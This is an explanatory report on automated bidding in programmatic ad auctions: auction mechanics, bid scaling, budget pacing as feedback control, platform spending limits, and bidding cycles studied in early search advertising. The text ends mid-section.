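# Automated Bidding in Programmatic Advertising Auctions as Evidence on Multi-Agent AI

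## How does an ad auction work, and which software takes part?

Programmatic advertising is the buying and selling of advertising space by software. The usual unit of sale is the impression, one showing of one ad to one person. An auction typically sets its price while the page or app is still loading, which is too fast for a human to bid. Advertisers give a budget and a goal to an autobidder, a program that bids for them against other advertisers' autobidders. Most autobidders combine a model that predicts how a person will respond to an ad with a control loop that raises or lowers bids to keep spending on track. Autobidders are not language models, but language models have begun to plan and adjust campaigns in a layer above them.

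WARC, a marketing research company, expects advertisers worldwide to spend $1.34 trillion in 2026, 11.9% more than in 2025, according to the press release in Podnews' *Global advertising spend surges 11.9% to $1.34trn this year despite consumer caution* (2026). Rijo (2026), in *WARC forecasts social media ad spend gains 21.3% to $394.6bn in 2026*, puts the combined share of social media, search and retail media (ads on shops' sites and apps) at 66.4%. All three normally sell ads by auction.

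This makes the market a natural place to look for evidence about what happens when many autonomous programs share an environment. The programs serve rival companies with separate goals, and one advertiser's win is often another's loss. They meet many times a second, so they have many chances to adapt to each other, and their mistakes cost money. Ad auctions also have a long history. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining algorithmic*, cites a Google white paper that dates the era of ad exchanges to 2007, and search engines were auctioning ads some years before that. But outsiders mostly lack the data. Companies keep their bids private, and even a complete record of bids would not show what each impression was worth to the advertiser. *Revenue in First- and Second-Price Display Advertising Auctions*, a study of learning bidders, gives this as the reason field data alone can rarely settle whether bidders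 are responding to each other as theory predicts.

### One impression, from page load to display

Suppose someone opens a recipe page on a phone, and the page has one empty ad slot. The publisher's ad server, the program that fills such slots, first looks for a campaign that the publisher's sales staff have already sold. If none fits, the slot goes to auction. In June 2026 IAB Tech Lab, which writes the industry's technical standards, published a twelve-step description of what happens next, and PPC Land's *IAB Tech Lab finally defines what a programmatic auction actually is* goes through each step.

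Code on the page or in the ad server calls several supply-side platforms (SSPs), usually at the same time. An SSP offers publishers' ad space to buyers and runs auctions for it. It stores each publisher's minimum price, accepted formats and blocked advertisers. It checks that the seller has the right to sell the slot, may add data about the audience, and chooses which buyers to ask. The choice of buyers is partly algorithmic, since an SSP may skip a buyer that its own model predicts won't respond.

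An ad exchange is the marketplace where SSPs meet buyers, though the same company often acts as both SSP and exchange. PubMatic, for instance, appears as a sell-side platform in IAB Tech Lab's *OpenRTB API Specification Version 2.5* (2016) and as an exchange in the study of learning bidders. OpenRTB is the common format for messages between the two sides, and the current version, 2.6, keeps the same message sequence as 2.5. The exchange sends out a bid request, in which the only required items are an identifier and a description of at least one impression. A typical request also includes the site or app, the device and its location, what the seller knows about the person, the minimum price, the pricing rule and a time limit in milliseconds.

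The request goes to demand-side platforms (DSPs), companies whose software bids for advertisers across many exchanges. A DSP can combine the request with its own data, such as a record that this phone's owner looked at flights yesterday. According to Google's *Authorized Buyers overview*, a guide for companies that buy through Google's exchange, the bidder analyses the impression, selects one advertiser from its clients, and responds with that advertiser's ad and a bid, or with an empty bid. Advertisers therefore compete inside the DSP before it sends any bid. The DSP does not see the other DSPs' bids, and often cannot tell how many there are.

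The advertiser supplies the budget, the target and the ad beforehand, and takes no part in individual auctions. It has the best idea of what a sale is worth to it, but the DSP learns only what the advertiser chooses to share about that value.

Google waits between 80 and 1,000 milliseconds for an answer, depending on the format and the type of auction, and excludes later answers. The whole process typically takes under a tenth of a second, according to the *MRC Digital Advertising Auction Transparency Standards* (2026) from the Media Rating Council, a US body that accredits audience measurement.

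The SSP discards late and malformed bids, then any that are below the minimum price or from blocked advertisers, and picks a winner from the rest. The winning bid goes to the publisher's ad server, which compares it with the winners from other SSPs and with the publisher's own campaigns. Google's *Bring more bids to the auction with Open Bidding* describes one form of this last round, a single auction in which outside exchanges compete with Google's own. A bid that wins at the SSP can still lose in this round, and even the final winner may never appear because the reader has already left the page.

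For this reason, OpenRTB has separate notices for winning and for billing. The DSP feeds the win notice into its pricing algorithm and records the money as spent when it receives the billing notice. An optional loss notice can give the reason a bid lost. Between the bid and the billing notice, the DSP does not know how much of the money it has offered it will owe, which makes a strict budget hard to keep.

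SSPs offer ad slots far more often than they sell them. PubMatic (2026) reports that it processed 337 trillion impressions in 2025, or about 920 billion a day. The Media Rating Council puts the number of auctioned ads delivered worldwide, across all companies, at "hundreds of billions" a day. Presumably most of PubMatic's offers found no buyer there or were for slots that other SSPs were offering at the same time.

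### What the winner pays

Say three advertisers want the slot on the recipe page. An airline's software estimates that a thousand such impressions would be worth $6 to it. For a shoe shop the figure is $4, and for a bank $3. (The trade quotes the price of a thousand impressions, or CPM, so a $6 CPM means 0.6 cents for this one.)

In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the next highest bid. If all three bid their values, the airline wins and pays $4, perhaps plus a cent. The airline has no reason to bid anything other than its value. If it bid $3.50, it would lose to the shoe shop and give up a gain of $2. Bidding $7 would change the result only if a rival bid between $6 and $7, and the airline would then pay more than the impression is worth. An autobidder in this kind of auction needs a good estimate of value and can ignore what its rivals are likely to do, at least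 while no budget limits it.

In a first-price auction the highest bidder wins and pays its own bid. Bidding $6 now guarantees the airline a gain of zero. It has to bid below its value, a practice called bid shading, and the right amount depends on the competition. If *v* is the value and *b* the bid, the expected gain is

(*v* − *b*) × probability of winning with *b*.

Suppose the airline's model gives a $4 bid a 50% chance of winning, a $4.50 bid 70% and a $5 bid 80%. The expected gains are $1.00, $1.05 and $0.80, so $4.50 is the best of these three bids. But the probabilities depend on how much the other bidders shade their bids, which depends on what they expect the airline to bid. Every program models a market made up largely of other programs. Most display exchanges moved from second-price to first-price rules in 2018 and 2019, according to PPC Land's *Real-time bidding*.

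According to a well-known theorem, the two rules bring the seller the same revenue on average if bidders draw their values independently from the same distribution and each maximises value minus payment. The second condition fits badly here, because an advertiser that has given a DSP a campaign budget generally wants all of it spent well rather than some of it returned.

The price also depends on which bids reach the auction. If the airline and the shoe shop use the same DSP, and that DSP forwards only its highest bid, a second-price exchange receives bids of $6 from the airline and $3 from the bank. The airline then pays $3 instead of $4, even though nobody bid dishonestly. OpenRTB lets a DSP send several bids for one impression, and the Media Rating Council's standards call for DSPs to do so where the exchange supplies the right identifiers.

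Sellers can set a reserve price, or floor, which is the lowest price they will accept. In the second-price auction, a $5 floor means the airline pays $5, because the floor replaces the shoe shop's bid. With a $7 floor, the slot goes unsold or to a buyer outside the auction. In the first-price auction, a $5 floor makes the airline raise its bid from $4.50 to $5. Advertisers distrusted floors in second-price auctions because a seller who could guess the top bid could set the floor just below it and take nearly all of the winner's gain. The Media Rating Council wants platforms to disclose their floors and apply the same floor to every buyer.

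A page of search results has several ad slots. In the standard design, the platform ranks the ads and charges each advertiser just enough to keep its place above the next one down. The pricing resembles that of a second-price auction, but bidding one's true value is not always best. Suppose an airline values a click at $6, its two rivals value one at $4 and $3, and the top slot brings 100 clicks and the second slot 80. If everyone bids their true value, the airline takes the top slot at $4 a click and gains $200. If it instead bid a little under $4, it would drop to the second slot, pay $3 a click and gain $240.

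Price is seldom the only criterion for choosing the winning ad. Platforms commonly use scores for an ad's relevance and quality to multiply or adjust its bid, so a lower bid with a better score can win.

### Independent bidders and platform-run bidders

On the open web, meaning the sites and apps of publishers who sell ad space through exchanges, DSPs from different firms bid against each other. The Trade Desk, an independent DSP, and Google's Display & Video 360 each have their own bidding software. Each firm builds its own models and answers to its own clients. Even here, there are fewer independent bidders than advertisers, because many advertisers use the same DSP. If a thousand advertisers use five DSPs, the number of separate systems bidding for them is closer to five than to a thousand, although each advertiser has its own budget.

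Google runs software on both the buying and selling sides of open-web advertising. MarTech's *Google shares details on how first price auctions in Google Ad Manager* described in 2019 how Google's buying tools bid in Google's exchange alongside other companies' DSPs. In April 2025, US federal judge Leonie Brinkema found that Google had illegally monopolised the markets for publisher ad servers and ad exchanges, and had unlawfully tied the two products together.

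Google Search and Meta's Facebook and Instagram use what the Media Rating Council calls "closed-loop" auctions, in which the platform owns the ad space, runs the auction and hosts every step. The platform usually supplies the autobidder as well. An advertiser on Google Search can set a target cost per sale, and Google's software then computes a bid for each auction and also decides the outcome. Rijo lists more than 20 signals that go into such a bid, including the wording of the search.

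For most purposes, a platform like this with ten thousand advertisers is one operator acting for many clients, rather than ten thousand agents. The advertisers have separate budgets and conflicting interests, but one company wrote the bidding program, trains its models, and can replace it for everybody overnight.

The difference affects what the evidence can prove. Stable prices on a platform could mean that competing programs have adapted to each other, or that an engineer designed the system to keep prices stable. If thousands of bids fall on the same afternoon, the most likely cause is a fault or an update in the shared software, rather than bidders learning from one another. Errors that would partly cancel out among separately built systems can affect every client at once. However, a single operator can see the whole market and switch off a faulty bidder, which no participant on the open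 web can do. The operator also earns more when prices rise, so its interests do not fully match those of its clients.

Outsiders can find it hard to tell which decisions the bidder makes and which the auctioneer makes. The Media Rating Council notes that an auctioneer may adjust a bid based on how likely a purchase is or how fast a campaign is spending. It asks platforms to disclose whether their software lowers bids or skips auctions to slow a campaign's spending. Platforms choose whether to be audited.

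### How much of the market is automatic?

According to the Media Rating Council, the "vast majority" of auction spending goes through closed platforms, and a smaller but still significant share goes through OpenRTB auctions. The Council gives no percentage, but US revenue figures allow a rough check.

IAB and PwC's *Internet Advertising Revenue Report* (2026), from the US trade body for online advertising and an accounting firm, puts US internet advertising revenue in 2025 at $294.6 billion. Search accounted for $114.2 billion, programmatic sales for $162.4 billion, and everything else for $18.0 billion, so software handled 90% of the buying outside search. Social media brought in $117.7 billion. If none of that counts as search, at least about $100 billion of it was programmatic, even if social media received all the non-programmatic revenue. That leaves at most $63 billion, roughly a fifth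 of all US internet advertising, for the open web and every other programmatic channel. The ten largest companies took 84.1% of the revenue, up from 80.8% a year earlier.

These figures measure automated buying, which is broader than autobidding. Programmatic sales include fixed-price deals with no auction, and a person can choose a bid that software only submits. There seems to be no reliable public figure for the share of spending that autobidders control, but the trend towards using them is clearer. Rijo reports that Microsoft set 1 October 2026 as the date for removing the field in which advertisers could cap the price of a click on new campaigns with automated strategies. In August, OpenAI made automated bidding the default for new ads in ChatGPT, though it acknowledged in its documentation that the strategy does not guarantee any particular cost per click or per sale.

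## How does an autobidder set its bids and spread its budget?

An advertiser can give an autobidder just a daily budget and a target cost per sale, and the software must turn these into a bid for each impression. *Complex Dynamics in Autobidding Systems* (Paes Leme, Piliouras and colleagues, 2024) divides the work into three tasks: predicting what each impression is worth to the advertiser, forecasting supply and prices, and choosing bids that meet the goal.

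For the first task, the platform or DSP trains a model on past clicks and sales. Suppose a shoe shop will pay $40 per sale on average. If the model predicts a 0.5% chance that a person clicks on the ad and a 2% chance that a click leads to a sale, the impression is worth 0.4 cents, or a $4 CPM. A model that overestimates every value by 20% does little harm, because the later steps scale all the bids until spending fits the goal. Errors that differ between impressions do more harm, because they lead the autobidder to buy the wrong impressions.

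The price forecast estimates how many impressions a given bid would win and what they would cost. It goes out of date quickly because rivals enter, leave and change their budgets during the day. Value models tend to be more stable, according to *Auto-bidding and Auctions in Online Advertising* (Aggarwal, Badanidiyuru and colleagues, 2024), a survey by Google researchers.

### From the goal to a bid

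Call the value of an impression *v* and its price *p*, which in a second-price auction is the highest rival bid. The advertiser has a budget *B* and a return-on-spend constraint, the rule that the value won must be at least a set multiple of the money spent. Dividing all values by that multiple makes the target return 1. (The shoe shop's $4 CPM is already on this scale.) The autobidder then has to choose which impressions to buy so that the total *v* is as large as possible, while

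total *p* ≤ *B*, and total *v* ≥ total *p*.

Suppose for now that the software knows every price in advance. Let μ be the extra value that one more dollar of budget would bring, and λ the extra value from relaxing the return rule by one dollar. Economists call such numbers shadow prices, and a constraint that isn't holding the campaign back has a shadow price of zero. Buying an impression adds *v* to the total. It also changes the slack in the return rule by *v* − *p*, which is worth λ(*v* − *p*), and it uses up budget worth μ*p*. The purchase is worthwhile if

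*v* + λ(*v* − *p*) − μ*p* ≥ 0, which means *p* ≤ *v*(1 + λ)/(λ + μ).

A second-price bidder can buy exactly these impressions by bidding the right-hand side, because its bid decides whether it wins and the rival's bid decides what it pays. The best bid is therefore

*b* = *v*(1 + λ)/(λ + μ).

The fraction is the same for every impression. It is the bid multiplier, and bidding this way is called uniform bid scaling.

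If only the return rule limits the campaign, μ is zero and the multiplier is 1 + 1/λ, which is above 1. The autobidder bids more than each impression is worth and uses the gains on impressions that cost less than their value to cover the losses on those that cost more. If only the budget limits the campaign, the multiplier is 1/μ. When the budget is tight, the multiplier is below 1, so every impression the autobidder buys costs less than it is worth and the campaign beats its target return.

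Campaigns with tight budgets should therefore show a surplus over their targets. *Budget-limited campaigns lost their 20% ROAS surplus in 3 weeks, smec finds* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the advertising firm smec found this surplus but that it later disappeared. Google had started changing how it optimises budget-limited campaigns on 17 August (Osmundson, 2026, *Google Ads Bidding Changes*) and completed the update on 27 August (Schwartz, 2026, *Google's August 17 Target-Based Bidding Update Finished August 27*). One firm's figures can't establish whether the update caused the loss. But a campaign that spends the same budget at a lower return gets less value for its money, which is the opposite of what the formula is meant to achieve.

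Paes Leme and colleagues illustrate the formula with four items and no budget limit. An autobidder that bids its exact values wins the first two items, which together are worth 8 and cost 7. The third item is worth 7 and costs 8. Raising every bid to 7/6 of value lifts the bid on the third item to about 8.17, enough to win it, while the fourth remains too expensive. The total value won rises from 8 to 15 and the total cost from 7 to 15, so the campaign exactly meets its target return of 1. A profit-maximising bidder would buy only the first two items and keep a profit of 1, which the autobidder gives up to win the third.

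When there are many small impressions, an autobidder does best by ranking them by value per dollar and buying from the top until it reaches a constraint. Using a single multiplier for all its bids achieves this. For example, with a multiplier of 7/6, the autobidder wins every impression that brings at least 6/7 of a dollar in value per dollar spent. With a few large items, another combination may fit the constraints better, though Paes Leme and colleagues cite earlier work showing that uniform scaling stays close to the best result.

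Google's bidder appears to work similarly. Tal Akabas, a product manager for Google Ads, said in October 2026 that bids on steady campaigns scale in proportion to a new target (Rijo, 2026, *Google Ads PM says target or budget changes cause no learning period*).

First-price auctions need a further step because the winner pays its own bid. Karlsson's *Multivariable feedback control for multi-constraint optimization in online advertising* describes a design in which one system estimates values, a second sets the multiplier, and a third shades the bid, lowering it below the scaled value. With a multiplier of 1, the airline in the earlier example did best by bidding $4.50 for an impression worth $6. A multiplier of 0.8 reduces the $6 to $4.80. If the chances of winning stay the same, the expected gain is now $0.40 from bidding $4 and $0.21 from bidding $4.50, so the airline should bid $4. The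 multiplier has fallen by 20% but the bid by only 11%, so the final bids no longer scale in proportion to the multiplier.

### Why not maximise profit?

Economists usually assume that bidders maximise value minus payment. Paes Leme and colleagues acknowledge that there is no consensus on why advertisers ask for a target return instead, but they offer some plausible reasons. One is that advertisers can check whether the autobidder hit the target. A shop, for example, knows what it spent and how many sales it got. To check that the autobidder had maximised profit, the shop would also need to know what would have happened at bids the software never made.

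According to *Chaos in Autobidding Auctions* (Anagnostides, Gemp and colleagues, 2026), it is often impossible to put a dollar value on a click or an impression. Companies also judge their marketing departments by overall return and use it to compare search ads with television or print.

Comparing channels by their average return has a known flaw, which is that the average can hide a bad last dollar. A firm deciding where to put its next dollar should look at what the last dollar in each channel brought in. In the four-item example, the average return is exactly on target, although the final purchase brings in 7 for 8 spent. Paes Leme and colleagues accept the objection in theory, but they reply that the cost of the last sale is very noisy because it rests on a single purchase, and that it is often unavailable for channels such as television.

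An advertiser can protect its profit by setting a higher target, but the autobidder will still make some purchases that fall short of that target and offset them with its best ones. This benefits the seller, whose revenue rises from 7 to 15 in the example.

### Pacing as a feedback loop

The shadow prices depend on auctions that haven't happened yet. The autobidder has to start with an estimate, usually from past data, and correct it as it spends the budget, a process called budget pacing.

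A common form of pacing multiplies bids by a number between 0 and 1. *Revenue Guarantees in Autobidding Platforms* (Caragiannis, Ipsen and Skoulakis, 2026) describes platforms where an advertiser enters start and end dates, a total budget and the most it would pay for each kind of impression. The platform scales those maximum prices down so that the budget lasts until the end date.

Balseiro and Gur (2019), in *Learning in Repeated Auctions with Budgets*, analysed a simple way to find the right multiplier, which they call adaptive pacing. Their bidder maximises profit within a budget *B* over *T* auctions, so the best bid is *v*/(1 + μ). After each auction, the software updates μ:

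new μ = μ + η(*p* − *B*/*T*), or zero if that is negative.

Here *p* is what the bidder just paid (zero if it lost), *B*/*T* is the planned average spending per auction, and η is the step size, which sets how strong the correction is. Suppose the bidder plans to spend 0.1 cents per auction and each win costs 0.6 cents. A win raises μ by 0.5η, which lowers later bids, while a loss reduces μ by 0.1η, which raises them. If the bidder wins one auction in six, the changes to μ cancel out and spending matches the plan.

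The method needs no forecast. If values and prices keep coming from the same distribution, its total shortfall against a bidder with perfect foresight is guaranteed to grow no faster than the square root of the number of auctions, so four times as many auctions at most roughly double the shortfall. Real traffic changes over the day, which breaks that assumption and leaves a much weaker guarantee. For instance, if the most valuable impression is worth five times the planned spending per auction, the bidder may get only a fifth of the best possible result.

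This is a form of PID control, the method a thermostat or cruise control uses to correct its error. A PID controller combines up to three corrections: a proportional one based on the current error, an integral one based on the accumulated past error, and a derivative one based on the error's rate of change. In adaptive pacing, μ is a running sum of spending errors, so it works like the integral correction alone.

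Now suppose the shoe shop wants to spend a $96 budget evenly between noon and 8 p.m. Once an hour, the software divides the remaining money by the remaining hours to get a new hourly plan. It then scales the bid multiplier by the new plan divided by the last hour's spending. The table assumes that hourly spending is proportional to the multiplier, which is only roughly true in practice.

| Hour | Bid multiplier | Spent | Left | Plan for next hour |
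|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 12–1 | 0.95 | $19 | $77 | $11 |
| 1–2 | 0.55 | $11 | $66 | $11 |
| 2–3 | 0.55 | $11 | $55 | $11 |
| 3–4 | 0.55 | $15 | $40 | $10 |
| 4–5 | 0.37 | $10 | $30 | $10 |
| 5–6 | 0.37 | $6 | $24 | $12 |
| 6–7 | 0.73 | $12 | $12 | $12 |
| 7–8 | 0.73 | $12 | $0 | – |

The first multiplier, 0.95, is too high, so the software lowers it at 1 p.m. At 3 p.m. traffic rises by 36%, so the same bids spend $15 instead of $11. At 5 p.m. traffic falls by 40%. The software corrects for each change an hour later. If the software had kept the multiplier at 0.95 all day, the budget would have run out at about 4:30 p.m.

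Spending evenly makes the shop bid twice as much for the same impression at 7 p.m. as at 5 p.m., whereas the bid formula calls for one multiplier all day. A plan that follows expected traffic keeps the multiplier closer to constant. Production systems also update the multiplier far more often than once an hour, and in Karlsson's design it changes every few minutes.

Instead of lowering its bids, an autobidder can bid the full amount but skip some auctions at random, which is called throttling. *Display Advertising with Real-Time Bidding (RTB) and Behavioural Targeting* (2016) describes a version that resets the participation rate, the share of auctions entered, in each time slot. Say the autobidder entered 40% of a million auctions and spent $5. The next slot has a budget of $6 and a forecast of 1.5 million auctions. Since spending should rise in proportion to the number of auctions entered,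 the new rate is 40% × (6/5) × (1/1.5), or 32%.

Throttling is simple, but it skips cheap impressions as often as expensive ones. If 100 batches of impressions are each worth $6, and half cost $2 while half cost $5, buying them all would cost $350. With a $100 budget, throttling buys about 29 batches at random, while a bidder that scales its bids down to $3 buys all 50 of the $2 batches.

Meta's default setting enters an ad into every relevant auction and adjusts the bid over the day, according to its *Pacing and Scheduling*. Advertisers can turn this off for a flash sale or a live event, but the ad then competes at its full maximum bid and may exhaust the budget early. *A Practical Guide to Budget Pacing Algorithms in Digital Advertising* (Chen, 2025) covers throttling, PID control and model predictive control, which plans spending over a period ahead, carries out the first step and then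 plans again.

### How a single pacing loop goes wrong

Several autobidders adjusting to each other can produce complicated behaviour, but a pacing loop can fail with only one bidder and perfectly steady traffic.

Suppose an autobidder plans to spend $10 an hour but spends $18 in the first hour. If it corrects by exactly the $8 gap, the next hour is on plan. If it corrects by one and a half times the gap each hour, spending goes to $6, then $12, then $9, and eventually settles at $10. If it corrects by twice the gap, spending alternates between $2 and $18 forever. Any stronger correction makes the swings grow until the bids reach zero or the budget runs out.

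Delay makes the problem worse. If each spending figure arrives an hour late and the software corrects for the whole gap it shows, hourly spending runs $18, $18, $10, $2, $2, $10 and then repeats, because the software keeps cutting bids after the excess has gone. Correcting for only a quarter of the gap avoids the cycle, but spending falls so slowly that an $80 budget meant for eight hours runs out early in the sixth.

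In *Stability and Controllability of Revenue Systems via the Bode Approach*, Niu and Chen (2025) use two standard measures from control engineering to find a safe setting between these extremes. The gain margin is how much more strongly spending could react to the multiplier before the loop becomes unstable, and the phase margin is how much more delay the loop could tolerate. They modelled an ad system that updates every ten seconds and found that both margins were negative without a properly designed controller, so spending would drift away from the plan. There are so many impressions on offer that a tiny change in the multiplier changes spending a lot. Their controller combines a weak proportional correction with an integral one, and leaves out the derivative part because it would amplify rapid fluctuations.

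Smoothing the spending data removes some noise but adds delay. Sales data is even noisier, because sales are rare. A campaign that averages four sales a day will have two or fewer, or six or more, on about 45% of days by chance alone (assuming sales are independent). An autobidder that reacts strongly to each day's return would mostly be reacting to luck. *Feedback Control for Small Budget Pacing* (2025) proposes a remedy for future work, which is to correct large, persistent errors strongly and small ones gently. Public comparisons of pacing methods are scarce, according to the paper, because trying an unproven method on live campaigns puts revenue at risk.

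Sales also arrive late, since many people buy days after seeing an ad. Karlsson's simulation uses an average delay of 48 hours, so only 40% of the value from a day's ads appears in the first daily report and another 24% in the second. A campaign exactly on target would at first appear to have 2.5 times its target cost per sale. A naive autobidder would cut spending sharply, then raise it again when late sales from the earlier ads made the cost per sale look low. Karlsson's controller avoids this by applying the same expected delay to spending before comparing it with sales, so in the first report it compares 40% of the spending with 40% of the sales.

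Karlsson points out that controlling budget and return at once can make the whole system unstable, because the feedback can switch from negative to positive. Suppose one loop adjusts μ to control spending and another raises λ whenever returns are too low, in order to reduce bids. With μ at 0.5, raising λ from 1 to 2 does lower the multiplier in the bid formula, from 1.33 to 1.2. But with μ at 2, the same change raises the multiplier from 0.67 to 0.75. Higher bids reduce the return further, so the loop raises λ again.

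Karlsson replaces direct adjustment of the two shadow prices with two control loops. Once a day, the outer loop sets the amount to spend, based on the return. The inner loop changes the multiplier every few minutes to spend that amount. The outer loop needs a minimum budget above zero because a campaign that buys nothing has no spending or sales, so the controller would have no error to correct and could get stuck at zero spending.

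In a simulated 30-day campaign, this design at first broke the return limit because of a poor starting value, then recovered. The simulation used artificial data, and Karlsson's proof of stability assumes that the delay is known and constant. Real campaigns are less predictable, and Karlsson's earlier article, *Feedback Control in Programmatic Advertising* (2020), describes the market a bidder is trying to control as nonlinear, random, changing over time and "poorly known".

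Advertisers can also disturb the loop by changing their bids or budgets. Meta warns that its system takes time to find the new best bid after a budget change, and advises advertisers to change bids or budgets at most two or three times a day, early in the day. Akabas claims that steady Google campaigns need no new learning period, which suggests that the platforms differ, or at least describe the adjustment differently.

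### What a daily budget means on the platforms

On the largest platforms, a daily budget is an average rather than a maximum, so the autobidder can spend more on days with better opportunities.

Google can charge most campaigns up to twice their average daily budget on a single day, and up to 30.4 times that budget in a month, according to Google's *About spending limits*. A campaign with a $10 budget can therefore cost $20 in a day and $304 in a month. Google's systems sometimes stop the ads too late, but if a day's clicks come to $23, the advertiser still pays only $20. Campaigns that pay only for conversions (sales or other desired actions) have no daily limit, but the monthly one still applies. Advertisers can't opt out of daily spending above the average budget, according to Google's *About overdelivery and your average daily budget*.

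In June 2026 Google extended the same logic to campaigns that run only on certain days of the week. Previously, Google aimed to spend $2,000 a month on a campaign with a $100 daily budget and 20 active days. It now aims for the full $3,040, even if the advertiser has changed nothing. For a campaign with ten active days, the target rises from $1,000 to $2,000, the most the daily limit allows.

Meta now allows spending of up to 75% over the daily budget in a single day, up from 25%, while still limiting weekly spending to seven times the daily budget, according to Meta's *Version 24.0* (2025). An advertiser with a $10 daily budget can therefore spend up to $17.50 in a day. The change had begun to reach some accounts months earlier, as Meta's *Introducing Graph API v23 and Marketing API v23* (2025) announced. Meta's *Budgets*, a help page updated in November 2025, still gives the old 25% limit.

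The total can be higher if an advertiser lets its ad sets (groups of ads with their own budgets) share money. According to Meta's *Ad Set Budget Sharing*, an ad set with a $10 daily budget can then spend up to $21 in a day and $84 in a week, with the extra money coming from other ad sets in the same campaign. OpenAI's *Daily budgets* likewise describes the daily budget for ads in ChatGPT as an average over the week from Sunday to Saturday.

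Under these rules, a campaign can exceed its daily budget for days before a weekly or monthly limit stops it. A faulty Google campaign that spent the maximum every day would take about 15 days to reach its monthly limit. On Meta, without budget sharing, a campaign could spend its whole weekly budget by the end of Wednesday and still be within the rules.

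## Do competing autobidders settle into stable prices?

Competing autobidders settle into stable prices in some markets but not in others. This depends on what the winner pays, how strongly each program reacts, and which bidders want the same items. A pacing loop that is stable when prices are fixed can become unstable when rivals also adjust, because each program's correction changes the prices the others face.

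### Bidding cycles in early search advertising

The clearest field evidence comes from Overture, a seller of search ads that Yahoo bought in 2003. Overture generally charged advertisers their own bid for each click. *Strategic bidder behavior in sponsored search auctions* (Edelman and Ostrovsky, 2007) examined all bids in 1,000 of its top keyword markets between 15 June 2002 and 14 June 2003. For most keywords and most of the year, the top bids rose in small steps, dropped suddenly, and then rose again.

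Two bidders are enough to make prices cycle in a first-price auction, where winners pay what they bid. Suppose a click is worth 60 cents to Ann's shop and 80 cents to Bob's, the minimum bid is 5 cents, and the page has two ad slots. If Ann bids 5 cents, Bob can take the top slot for 6. Ann then bids 7, Bob bids 8, and so on, since each raise costs a cent or two and wins the better slot. Once Bob bids 61 cents, Ann can't outbid him without making a loss. Any lower bid gets her the second slot, so she cuts her bid to 5 cents. Bob is now paying 61 cents for a slot he could have for 6, so he cuts his bid too, and the climb begins again. In a second-price auction, Bob's bid would not set his own price, so he would gain nothing by cutting it.

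Overture offered a program that followed much the same steps. An advertiser entered the most it would pay for a click, and the program raised the bid a cent at a time to reach the highest slot available within that limit. It lowered the bid whenever a smaller one would keep the same slot. When two advertisers used such programs on the same keyword, their bids repeatedly climbed and then dropped sharply in a sawtooth pattern, although neither program learned or forecast anything.

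The effect on Overture's revenue is less clear. If Ann and Bob competed for a single slot, and the price spent equal time at each step from 5 to 60 cents, Overture would earn an average of 32.5 cents a click, compared with 60 cents in a second-price auction. To estimate the actual loss, Edelman and Ostrovsky took each advertiser's highest bid in a week as its true value, then calculated revenue under an auction that charges each advertiser for the value the others lose because of its presence. This auction would have earned 7% to 9% more than Overture's did on keywords with at least ten bidders, but about a third less on average across all keywords. They considered the crowded keywords more relevant because competition was growing. Their method also probably understates values, since even an advertiser's highest bid may be below what a click is worth to it.

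By 2005, Google and Yahoo had moved to auctions based on second-price rules. Edelman and Ostrovsky recorded the top ad for ten search terms about every seven minutes for 12 days, and the median stay at the top was 14 minutes on both sites. In some markets the top ad changed far less often, and one travel company held the top place for "car rent" on Yahoo throughout. Edelman and Ostrovsky did not have bid data, so they could not tell whether the rapid changes came from bidding cycles or from technical causes.

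*Cyclical Bid Adjustments in Search-Engine Advertising* (Zhang and Feng, 2011) uses bids for one keyword in a first-price auction and one in a second-price auction. The first-price data covers a Yahoo (formerly Overture) keyword for all of 2002, with 49 bidders and 1,800 bid changes. The second-price data covers a keyword on Baidu, the Chinese search engine, from April to July 2009. The Baidu records list clicks, so if an advertiser changed its bid several times between two clicks, only the last change appears.

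Zhang and Feng assumed that every bid belongs to one of two hidden phases, a climb or a collapse. They used a regression to estimate a separate equation for each phase and the probability of moving from one phase to the other. On Yahoo, a climbing bid had a 94% chance of being followed by another, so climbs averaged 1/(1 − 0.94), or about 17 bids. A collapse took about one bid. They multiplied the cycle's length in bids by the median time between bids to get a cycle of 28.93 hours on Yahoo and 7.76 hours on Baidu.

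Those figures probably describe busy periods. Some gaps between bids were very long, so the mean gap on Yahoo was 4.77 hours, compared with a median of 1.63. Using the mean would give cycles of about 85 hours on Yahoo and 28 on Baidu.

Bids in a second-price auction can cycle for a different reason. The advertiser in second place can raise its bid to one cent below the leader's without paying any more, and the leader then pays almost its full bid. If the two advertisers value clicks similarly, the leader may prefer to drop to the minimum bid and leave the top slot to its rival. Zhang and Feng's model produces this cycle only by assuming that an advertiser choosing between equally profitable bids picks the one that costs its rival most.

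They also doubted that software caused all of the cycling. A program that checks a keyword every ten minutes should leave gaps between bids that are multiples of ten minutes, and they found no such regularity in either market. People reacting to each other could have produced at least part of the pattern.

### Scaling all bids together

Overture's program set the bid for each keyword separately. In *Dynamics of bid optimization in online advertisement auctions*, Borgs, Chayes and colleagues (2007) studied a rule closer to a modern bid multiplier. An advertiser bids the same fraction of its value on every keyword and adjusts that fraction daily. If its budget runs out before the day ends, it lowers the fraction slightly. Otherwise it raises the fraction slightly, up to a maximum of 1. In a first-price auction, this gives the advertiser the same return on every keyword it wins.

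They found that this rule can also cycle. For example, two advertisers might compete for one keyword with 1,000 impressions a day. Each has a $500 budget and values an impression at $1. One bids 50 cents and the other bids half a cent more. The higher bidder wins almost every impression but runs out of money near the end of the day, so it lowers its bid for the next day. The other has money left, so it raises its bid. They swap places the next day and keep swapping. The price stays near 50 cents, although both would pay up to $1.

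Borgs and colleagues proposed lowering each bid by a small random percentage in every auction. Two nearly equal bidders then split the impressions instead of taking turns winning them all. At 50 cents, each bidder spends only about $250 a day, so both raise their bids until they settle close to $1, which doubles the seller's revenue.

They proved that with this change, bids in first-price auctions settle if the daily adjustments are small enough. For second-price auctions, they had only simulations. In 150 randomly generated markets, the random change raised revenue and efficiency in 79% to 97% of cases, depending on the measure, but the average gain was only 1.5% to 5%. The two-advertiser example is therefore much worse than a typical market. *Pacing Equilibria in Abstract Mechanisms* (Afiouni and Kroer, 2026) later extended the convergence proof to a wider class of auctions and other allocation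 systems.

The swapping depended on a tiny difference in bids deciding who won a whole day's impressions. In display advertising, values already vary between impressions, which probably has a similar smoothing effect.

### Two bidders settle, three can cycle

Paes Leme and colleagues studied autobidders with a return target and no budget limit. To isolate the effect of competition, they assumed that every autobidder knows its values exactly and that the same items are on sale forever. Let *U* be a bidder's slack, the value it wins minus what it pays. Each multiplier *m* then changes in proportion to its owner's slack:

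d*m*/d*t* = *U*(*m*).

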